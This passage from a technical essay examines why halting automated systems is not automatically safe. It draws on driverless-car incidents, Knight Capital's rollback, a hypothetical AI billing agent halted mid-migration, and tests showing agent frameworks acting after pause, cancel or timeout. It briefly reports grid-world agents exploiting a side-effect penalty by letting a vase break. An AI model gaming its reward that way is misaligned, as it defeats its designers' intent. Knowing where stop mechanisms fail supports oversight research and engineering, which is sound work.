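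*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines this problem in cars driven remotely over a mobile network. If the connection drops, the simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. The researchers simulated such a stop on an urban road with another vehicle close behind, and varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. They found that rear-end collisions were plausible in everyday situations. In one scenario, a truck hits the stopped car and pushes it onto the pavement, where it endangers pedestrians. In another, the truck driver stops in time but the driver behind the truck does not, so the car's emergency stop causes a crash between two other vehicles.

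The scenario requires little more than a lost connection, which triggers the braking by itself, and a vehicle following too closely, which is common. But the simulations do not show how often connections drop or how often a crash would follow.

Regulators have also dealt with unnecessary braking. In December 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into hard braking by driverless cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise recalled its cars in 2024, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the risk as a rear-end collision with a road user following closely.

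*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) compares braking alone with evasive steering in simulations of an automated car approaching a truck that blocks the road at a T-junction. The simulations covered 1,165 combinations of speed, from 30 to 72 km/h, and time to collision on a dry road. Steering avoided the collision in 81% of them, and braking alone in 45%. The average speed at impact was 18.9 km/h with braking alone and between 9.0 and 9.3 km/h with steering.

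The advantage depended on how much time and room the car had. Steering always avoided the truck when the car had more than 1.3 seconds to spare, but with 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy avoided it in more than 27% of cases. In a small set of tests with a narrow gap, dodging around the truck never worked, while braking worked half the time. On very slippery roads, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed.

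These percentages are shares of the simulated combinations, so they do not predict shares of real crashes. Arab and colleagues also assume that the car correctly locates itself and everything around it, but a car whose sensors have failed might steer into someone it has not detected. They list a false alarm as a hazard, because swerving for no reason could cause a crash. They also studied imminent collisions, which the ISO standard assigns to collision avoidance and not to the minimal risk manoeuvre. Their result is a reason not to assume that braking is always the cautious choice, but it doesn't show where a car with a failed component should stop.

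### Cars that stopped in the way

Even a gentle stop can block the road for someone who urgently needs it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 reports of trouble involving driverless vehicles, mostly in California and Texas between 2022 and 2026, from news stories, a court case, a public hearing and complaints by San Francisco's transport agency. The agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses, light rail and streetcars.

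The most serious recent case happened in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Emergency workers had to steer the car away by hand. The car hit nobody, so a safety record that counts only collisions would omit the incident. The reports do not establish whether the delay harmed any of the victims.

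In another Austin case, from 2024, several cars pulled over during severe weather, as designed. Stopping was sensible in those conditions, but some of the cars partly blocked traffic where they stopped, including on a ramp.

Cars that share software and a network can also stop together. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped close together in traffic lanes in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not clear the road. Engineers usually assess a minimal risk condition for one car at a time, but ten stopped cars may close a street that drivers could still get through if only one had stopped. Kröger and Brettin similarly argue that a fleet could run out of acceptable space on the shoulder if several cars needed it at once.

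Requests for human help can pile up in the same way. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stalled in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that Saturday. But so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

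Such a queue can grow quickly even when the remote workers are as fast as usual. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 cars a minute send requests, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. After five minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes.

The cars in San Francisco were in working order. They were programmed with the rule for a dead traffic light and had followed it thousands of times that day. Having a car check with a person was a reasonable precaution when one car was uncertain at one junction, but it worked badly when a single event made many cars uncertain at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, which amounts to raising their autonomy in that situation.

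Tandon and colleagues conclude that driverless cars need to do more than stop when they are uncertain. They want cars to recognise police officers and firefighters, understand spoken instructions and gestures, and accept guidance from people nearby or at a distance. These abilities would have been useful in Austin, where the people who needed the car to move were standing next to it. Remote guidance would probably have helped less during the power cut, because a shortage of remote workers had held the cars up.

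### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Making a car pull over to stop it blocking a lane can go wrong, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows.

A woman was crossing a road against the signal when traffic blocked her path, and she stopped in front of a Nissan driven by a human. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car was approaching. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next using two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

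| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath |
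| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her with it |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. According to Cruise's summary of the investigations, the car moved again because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over. If it had recognised a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

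In its defect report to NHTSA, Cruise wrote that the car pulled the woman forward "rather than remaining stationary", and it recalled 950 vehicles. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), warns that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable in its summary, but Koopman uses Exponent's figures to argue that the car could have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman also warns that Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible. There is little to dispute about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

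Tandon and colleagues include the case in their table of stopping incidents, but the car dragged and injured the woman because it did not stay stopped. Once she was under the car, staying still in the lane would have been much safer than pulling over. When firefighters arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. The case is therefore a poor example of stopping as a hazard, though it does show how a car can do harm while looking for a better place to stop.

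Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking streets could have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to get out of traffic quickly, although neither investigation establishes this. If so, an effort to keep stopped cars from blocking streets made stopping after a crash much more dangerous. A car that always clears the road after a crash will sometimes move while a person is trapped, but always waiting will sometimes block a road needlessly.

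Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. The car should also locate all nearby pedestrians, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. In this case, a few seconds' delay would have let the remote staff see what had happened, since they connected within five seconds of the impact. The car might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres if wheel slip had not stopped it early.

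### Getting a stopped car moving again

Standards focus much more on reaching a minimal risk condition than on leaving one. Kröger and Brettin argue that most research and regulation covers only what happens until the car stops, although someone still has to decide what to do with the car after that. Their article is about private cars that drive themselves on approved roads.

They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have stopped, in three groups. Some are failures or changes during normal operation, such as a software error, a lost radio connection, flash ice or a passenger grabbing the controls. Others arise at the edge of the operational design domain, such as when the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The last group covers events that the designers underestimated or did not consider.

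The reason a car stopped determines what has to change before it can move again. If heavy rain stopped it, it can wait for the rain to pass. If it lost its backup power supply, it may seem to drive normally but will have no power if the main supply fails. If a landslide blocked the road, the car may be working perfectly but unable to continue.

A remote operator then has three main options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin examine how the choice changes with the car's position.

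- **In a motorway lane**, the operator has a strong reason to move the car. But the connection may drop halfway, a fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving.
- **On a motorway shoulder**, moving can be worse than staying. Even if the car is working again, it has to join fast traffic from a standstill.
- **On a slower road**, the operator should usually try to get the car out of the lane. Once it is at the side, there is normally time to send someone to collect it.

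Karakaya's simulator experiments offer some evidence that rejoining traffic is risky, even with a person in the car. When a car had stopped automatically behind an obstacle on a motorway, most participants did not use the free shoulder to get past. They pulled out to the left from a standstill and drove slowly in the middle lane, where other traffic would be approaching at speed. Karakaya concludes that drivers also need help with rejoining traffic.

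A remote operator may know even less than a driver in the car. The operator needs reliable information about the vehicle, its passengers and its surroundings, and most of that comes from the car. The fault that stopped the car may also have damaged its sensors or its connection. A person taking over from an AI agent that has lost its read tool is in a similar position.

The rules give the operator little help. EU law lets a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. It leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. German rules let a remote operator approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or, if asked, suggest another. Under Swiss rules, if the car cannot move itself, only a driver at the scene may move it. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for removing a car with an unrepaired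 fault, or for a car that can still drive but has lost part of its equipment.

To see how complicated these decisions become, they built "scenario trees" for five of the causes. Each tree begins with a cause, such as a power failure, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. In most cases the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. Many branches then ended in a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They show what an operator might face, but not how often, because the branches have no probabilities.

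Sometimes a car may have no acceptable option, because it is in a dangerous place and moving it is dangerous too. Kröger and Brettin propose dealing with this before the trip starts, by keeping a car out of any area where it could not stop at an acceptable level of risk, even if it can handle the driving there.

Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote driving. In their example, an automated car reaches roadworks it cannot handle, so a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system may be unable to perform a proper manoeuvre because the car is outside the system's operational design domain. Improving the network would make such failures rarer but could not rule them out. They propose a separate system in the car used only for the minimal risk manoeuvre, and would allow remote driving only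 where that system can perform it.

This rule would answer much of the objection to stopping, but a company that applied it strictly might have to keep its cars off long bridges, narrow tunnels and motorways without shoulders. The equivalent for an AI agent is to refuse to start a step that it could not safely abandon. The billing agent could not follow such a rule without design changes, because every batch includes a period when 50 customers have no charge in either service.

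### The collisions that stopping prevents

Most of the incidents above come from lists of things that went wrong, which give a distorted picture of stopping. Passengers complain when a driverless car stops in a lane and blocks a bus, and journalists may report it. But if a car with a failing sensor stops and so avoids hitting a cyclist ten seconds later, nobody knows that a collision was avoided. Tandon and colleagues' 11 entries include no count of the stops that caused no trouble, so they cannot show how often stopping is a mistake.

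Seven of the 11 entries describe a vehicle that stopped or stood in the way, and one of those was a delivery robot, not a car. In the other four, the danger or trouble came from movement. A car moved off briefly after police had pulled it over, another drove away from officers during a stop, cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Five of the entries come from a single public hearing.

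In published analyses, Waymo reports that its driverless cars, which use these fallbacks, are involved in about 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. That record would be hard to achieve if stopping were usually the wrong response.

However, the figure covers everything the cars do, so it does not isolate the effect of their fallbacks. It also counts only crashes involving a Waymo car, so it would miss a delayed ambulance or a crash between two other vehicles behind a Waymo that had braked. Crash statistics can therefore understate the risk of stopping, which incident lists exaggerate. A fair test would need to record where each fallback stop happened, how long it lasted and what happened to the people nearby, and compare that with what would have happened if the car had continued.

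Sometimes the danger clearly comes from continuing. Suppose a driverless car reaches a stretch of motorway closed for construction, where police cars are holding back traffic. If it treats the police cars as obstacles and drives round them, it could hit workers or machinery on the road beyond.

The vehicle should instead stop in the motorway lane behind the police cars. A motorway lane is usually the worst place on the road to stop, but here the police have already stopped everyone else.

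## Halting an agent partway through an action

A halted AI agent can be dangerous because its work is unfinished, as when the billing agent stops between cancelling charges and replacing them. This differs from a stopped car, which is dangerous mainly because traffic keeps moving around it.

Whether a halt leaves such a gap depends on how the agent's tools apply changes. Database engineers have studied this problem for decades, because a computer can also crash partway through a job.

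### Commit points and in-doubt states

An action is atomic if it either takes effect completely or has no effect. If a company keeps its old and new charges in a single database, a program can cancel an old charge and create its replacement as one atomic action, called a transaction. If the program crashes halfway, the database discards the cancellation and the old charge remains.

An action's commit point is the moment it takes effect, after which the tool that performed it cannot undo it alone. Halting an atomic action just before its commit point does no damage, because nothing has happened yet. But the billing agent works with two separate services, so each batch of 50 cancellations and 50 new charges has 100 commit points.

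Once an action has committed, only compensation can counteract it. Compensation is a new action meant to cancel the first one's effect, such as a refund after a charge. Both remain on the customer's bank statement, and the account may have been overdrawn in between.

An action is in doubt when whoever must handle it cannot tell whether it has committed or will commit. A running agent can resolve the doubt by repeating the request if it is idempotent, but a halted agent can't send anything, so the doubt lasts until someone else investigates.

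### Two-phase commit and the blocked participant

*Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes how two-phase commit makes changes in separate databases take effect together. One program, the coordinator, asks every participant whether it can commit, and each participant votes. The coordinator then tells them all to commit if every vote is yes, or to abort if any vote is no.

Suppose both billing services supported the protocol. The old service would prepare to cancel a charge, the new one would prepare to create the replacement, and each would vote yes. A yes vote is binding, so each service would then have to be able to carry out either decision, and neither could decide alone.

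If the coordinator fails at this point, the old service can't safely cancel the charge, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. Keeping the charge is also unsafe, because the coordinator may have told the new service to commit just before failing. The services have to wait, and Gray and Lamport's *Consensus on Transaction Commit* describes this blocking as the protocol's classic weakness.

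Blocking protects the data, since no customer ends up with two charges or none. But the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, advise against leaving a prepared transaction waiting for long, because it keeps its locks, which stop other programs from changing the same records. A long wait also interferes with routine clean-up, which in extreme cases could force the whole database to shut down.

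An AI agent is therefore a poor choice of coordinator if people expect to halt it without notice. Gray and Lamport instead use 2F + 1 coordinators, which can make progress as long as F + 1 of them are working. With three coordinators, one can fail without blocking anyone. A company could have its agent propose each change and leave the commit decision to such a group, which keeps running when someone halts the agent.

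However, many of the services that agents use have no prepare step. A mail server, for example, either sends a message or doesn't. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that controls when agents' actions take effect, lists mail servers along with ordinary web interfaces and file operations.

### Sagas

Two-phase commit also suits long tasks badly, because the participants hold their locks until the end. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, each of which commits by itself. Every step T has a compensating step C. The database system guarantees one of two outcomes for a saga of n steps:

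T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it fails after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

So either the saga finishes, or the system compensates for the committed steps in reverse order. A plain halt leaves T₁ to Tⱼ in place, with nothing running to finish the saga or compensate for them.

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the database system is responsible for the compensation. If the billing agent itself decides when to restore charges, halting the agent also halts the recovery. A separate recovery program with its own credential avoids this, provided that program also keeps the list of completed steps.

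Compensation is harder when other people and programs can see and act on each step before the saga ends. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, address cases where the transaction to be undone has already affected others. The alternative is a cascading abort, which also undoes every transaction that relied on the first, but this is rarely possible outside a database. Suppose the company's login system closes an account whenever its charge disappears. Restoring the charge would not reopen the account, so the compensating step must do that too.

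### The billing agent halted in its ninth batch

Suppose someone halts the billing agent after it has finished eight batches and cancelled 30 old charges in the ninth. It has moved 400 customers to the new service. Another 30 have no charge in either service, and 570 still have their old charges, including the other 20 in the ninth batch.

Small changes to the plan or the circumstances lead to different states:

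| Circumstances of the halt | State of the 1,000 customers | Ways to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels old charges first | 400 moved, 30 on neither service, 570 on the old one | Create 30 new charges or restore 30 old ones |
| The agent creates new charges first | 400 moved, 30 on both services, 570 on the old one | Cancel either set of 30 charges |
| The confirmation of the next cancellation is lost | 400 moved, 30 on neither service, 1 unknown, 569 on the old one | Check the unknown customer, then repair as in the first row |
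| Someone revokes the credential for the old service | The same as the first row | Create 30 new charges |
| Someone revokes both credentials | The same as the first row | None for the agent: someone else needs access |

If the agent creates the new charges before removing the old ones, halting it partway leaves some customers billed twice rather than not at all. At $40 a month, the company would overcharge customers by $1,200 instead of collecting that amount late. Most companies would probably rather bill late than overcharge people. But if a missing charge cuts off a customer's phone or insurance, a double charge followed by a refund could do less harm.

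A better plan is to create each new charge with a start date several weeks away and cancel the old charge before that date. A halt between the two steps does no harm until the start date, so someone has time to notice the unfinished change and fix it.

The agent could also finish one customer before starting the next. Suppose each request takes 5 seconds and the agent spends 100 seconds reading records before each batch. With the original plan, some customers are on neither service for about 495 of every 600 seconds, so a halt at a random moment has a more than 80% chance of leaving customers in that state. If the agent handles one customer at a time, the chance is still about 40%, but at most one customer is affected.

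The lost confirmation matters less here than it would for a new charge. Cancelling a particular charge twice usually has the same effect as cancelling it once, so whoever takes over can repeat the request. Restoring the charge without checking is riskier, because if the cancellation never went through, the customer could end up with two charges in the old service.

Restarting can also make the damage permanent. An agent that restarts the ninth batch by listing customers with an old charge won't find the 30 whose charges it has already cancelled. It could skip them, finish the migration and report success. To avoid this, the agent needs a record of each step outside its working memory, including the amount and date of every charge it cancels.

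Researchers have paid little attention to halts that also revoke the credential needed for the repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information and commitments over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. None of those works tested whether a system could reverse its tools' effects after its authority had lapsed.

The halt may still have been the right decision, but those 30 customers need attention either way.

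### Knight Capital and a harmful rollback

Undoing a change can be worse than leaving it in place. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its automated trading system went wrong for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, explains how an attempted rollback spread the fault.

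Knight's system split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to the market. In the days before the incident, Knight installed new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician failed to install it on one of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The missed server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on the old code.

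When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag activated the old code, which kept sending child orders without checking whether the parent order had been filled. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders then activated the old code on those servers as well, which the SEC found "worsened the problem".

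The old code had sat on the servers for years without causing this problem, but it was no longer safe to return to once flagged orders began arriving. Knight's staff restored an earlier state of the servers, which had been harmless only because no flagged orders were arriving then.

The billing agent could make a similar mistake. If the company raises its prices or a customer cancels a subscription by phone while the agent is halted, restoring the old charge would bill the customer wrongly. A compensating step, like any other step, has to check current conditions before it runs.

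Knight's case is also strong evidence for stopping. Its system made more than 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, an average of roughly 89,000 a minute. Disconnecting it from the market early would have prevented most of them. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the system when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

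But disconnecting would not have reversed the trades already made. When the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost the $460 million on these unwanted positions, whose value could keep changing after the system stopped.

### A robot holding a load

A machine may be holding something up when it is stopped. If a robot arm loses power while lifting a heavy part, brakes in its joints usually lock the arm in place, but a gripper that holds the part with a vacuum pump or an electromagnet may drop it.

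IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors and other moving parts. A category 1 stop uses power to slow the machine in a controlled way, then cuts the power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop slows the machine the same way but leaves the power on.

A category 2 stop can keep the gripper closed, but a machine that still has power can move unexpectedly if its controls fail, and someone may be reaching into it. The standard therefore requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1. Engineers can make these stops safer by using a gripper that a spring holds shut, so that cutting the power does not release the part.

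Immediately killing the billing agent's program and revoking its credentials resembles category 0. Letting it finish the batch before revoking them resembles category 1, and pausing it with its credentials intact resembles category 2. If an attacker controls the agent, category 0 may be the right choice even though it leaves 30 customers without a charge. Like fitting the spring, giving each new charge a later start date makes an abrupt stop less harmful.

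### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Research on side effects in AI has run into the same problem. A side effect here is a disruption that the task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied ways to discourage such effects by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

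total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′).

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. Three common baselines give different results for the billing agent halted in its ninth batch.

| Baseline | State for comparison | Pressure on the billing agent |
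|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Restore the 30 charges, but also reverse changes made by other people |
| Inaction | The world now if the agent had never acted | Restore the 30 charges, and perhaps move the other 400 customers back too |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | None while it waits |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines with simple learning agents in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person. With the starting state as the baseline, some agents took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. With the inaction baseline, some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken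 if they had done nothing.

The stepwise baseline avoided both problems, but it treats whatever the agent has already done as part of the starting state. Once the billing agent has cancelled 30 charges, "doing nothing" means leaving those customers without a charge, so waiting adds no further penalty. Creating the missing charges might add one, depending on how the designer measures deviation.

One remedy is to forecast, after each action, what would happen if the agent did nothing more, and to penalize the action for any delayed harm it would cause. The agent would then be penalized for the missing bills when it cancelled the charges. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that this still gives the agent no reason to repair the damage. In the paper's example, an agent has to open a door to do its task, and a vase will eventually break if the door stays open.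 The agent is penalized when it opens the door and then has no incentive to close it. The paper recommends comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted.

The forecast also has to cover a long enough period. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, discusses a baseline in which the agent does nothing from now on, which is what a halt does. If invoices go out in 12 days and the forecast covers only a week, halting in the middle of the ninth batch looks harmless.

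Krakovna and colleagues give a more extreme example in their conclusion. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when compared with that outcome. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but note that this is hard to define for tasks in general. For the billing agent, a comparable baseline would be to finish the current batch and then wait.

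This research is about training agents, and its grid worlds are far simpler than a billing system. It is still useful for thinking about halts because it shows that using "no action" as the baseline is a choice. Calling a stopped agent safe assumes that the world will be all right without further action from it, and the agent's own earlier actions may have made that untrue.

### Staging an agent's effects

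Several research groups have tried to move the commit point to the end of an agent's task, so that a halt before then changes nothing. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a unit of agent work that commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the work's effects or compensates for them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of this kind that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy, called shadow state. The agent sees its edits there, but the real files stay unchanged. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, Cordon holds the request in an outbox.

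At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the changes together, including what information the agent used for each one. If they pass, Cordon commits them by updating the real files and releasing the requests. If they fail, or someone halts the task, it discards the copy and cancels the requests. Stopping before the commit is then about as safe as the argument for lower autonomy assumes.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which a harmful effect emerged over several steps. In one kind of task, the agent read a secret, summarised it and sent the summary outside the company. An agent with no protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before the commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these tasks to contain the kind of risk Cordon looks for, so the comparison is weak evidence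 of how often Cordon would help in ordinary use.

The rollback tests are more relevant to halting. In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon removed every trace of the failed step from the files, and the task could resume each time. The rollback itself took a median of 4 milliseconds. Two standard commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to files, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials. It failed when the agent had changed file permissions, which Git did not restore.

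Staging had little effect on ordinary work. On one standard test, agents scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On another, they scored 100% in both conditions. When a person approved every risky step, the average time for the 45 risky tasks, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix treats effects differently depending on whether it can reverse them. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them later, and holds back the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

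The researchers tested Atomix with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because a tool had failed, the plan had changed or the task had otherwise been abandoned. A system that could only compensate for actions afterwards sent 400 of them, which could not be recalled. Atomix sent none, and it sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases. This protection depends on someone classifying every tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the unwanted ones.

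### Effects that no system can hold back or reverse

Cordon could hold a whole batch of the billing agent's requests in its outbox, so that if someone halted the agent while it was preparing the batch, all 50 customers would keep their old charges. Cordon would still have to send 100 separate requests at the end, and a failure while sending them could leave customers on neither service. If each request takes a tenth of a second, this dangerous period shrinks from about eight minutes to ten seconds.

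Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no program in this position can close the gap completely. When a task has two or more irreversible effects in different services, the program must release them one after another, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. Only the services can prevent this, by offering something like the prepare step of two-phase commit. If a release keeps failing, Atomix stops and records whether each effect went out.

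If Cordon crashes while a command is running and has only a partial record of the results, it asks for a manual review, because the record doesn't show how far the command got. It doesn't resend a request that may have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Both systems can control only the actions that pass through them. Cordon blocks tools that can't describe their effects, or records that an effect is outside its control. Even a successful compensation may have lasting effects, such as a hotel's cancellation fee or a booking that another customer lost because the room looked taken.

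Reversing the agent's own state can also be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that deleting steps from an agent's conversation does not undo file changes or requests it has sent. The deleted steps may also keep influencing the agent. They cite an audit of models whose servers kept stored calculations from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, these calculations changed a later decision, even though the attempt's text was no longer in the conversation. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

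Some effects can't wait until the end because the agent needs their results. If an agent emails a supplier to ask for a price, it can't finish the order until the supplier replies.

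## Pausing, cancelling and resuming an agent

A person who orders an agent to stop usually assumes that it will do nothing more. This assumption is the third premise of the argument for lower autonomy, and it commonly fails in two ways. The software that runs the agent may carry out an action after reporting that the agent has stopped, or the agent may keep working after it receives a request to stop. Even when a stop works, someone has to restart the work without repeating or losing any of it.

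Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that passes messages between the model and its tools. Frameworks typically offer three ways to stop an agent: an approval pause, which holds a sensitive action until a person approves it; a cancel command; and a timeout for work that takes too long.

### What a stop should guarantee

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these stops in six frameworks against four guarantees:

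1. While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so a tool may keep calculating after a stop without breaking a guarantee. The frameworks' makers do not formally promise these guarantees, which Khan infers from function names and documentation. The documentation for LangGraph, a widely used framework, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points". Some developers may want unrelated work to continue during a pause, and Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say which behaviours are bugs. But a person who clicks "reject" will probably believe that nothing happened.

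The tests did not need an AI model because they examined what a framework does with a plan, regardless of who or what wrote it. Each test was a small program that used one kind of stop and a tool that wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked the log to see when the action happened and how many times. No framework met all the guarantees that applied to it.

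| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resume | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
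| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Acts late, then reports the timeout |

### Four ways a stop can fail

Suppose the billing agent proposes, in the same step, to cancel a customer's old charge and create the new one. Only the new charge needs approval, so the framework holds it but cancels the old one immediately. An engineer notices that the new amount is wrong and rejects it. Because the old charge has already been cancelled, the customer now has no charge in either service.

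In Khan's tests, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver the person's decision, so answering faster would not help. In one demonstration, the agent's request reached a test web server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see which actions take effect during a pause. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect while the run was waiting. None of the 363 actions placed after the request on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid this failure by placing every action that depends on the decision after the approval request.

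The second failure happens when a run resumes, because LangGraph reruns a paused step from the start. Suppose one step charges a customer and then asks an engineer to approve the email announcing the charge. When the engineer approves, the step reruns and charges the customer again. LangGraph's documentation warns that steps rerun. Three of the other frameworks save the results of completed work and did not repeat the action. An idempotent request would also prevent the double charge.

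A crash can have the same effect. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph that made recovery depend on the computer. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated an action and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action.

Cancellation can fail because many tools run on a separate thread, which works alongside the main program and keeps going when that program stops. Suppose an engineer cancels the billing agent's run, finds 30 cancelled charges and starts to restore them. A request already under way then cancels a 31st charge, which is not on the engineer's list. All five Python frameworks let such an action through. In three of them, Khan also tested a tool that shared the main thread, and cancellation stopped it cleanly. The equivalent tool in LangGraph.js still acted. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on a programming detail that the person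 cancelling never sees.

A timeout can mislead the agent as well as the operator. If the billing agent allows ten seconds for a new charge and the service takes twelve, the framework reports a timeout, the agent tries again, and the customer may pay twice. The frameworks differed most on this test. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt, so a developer discovers the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI waits past the deadline, lets the action take effect, and then reports a timeout.

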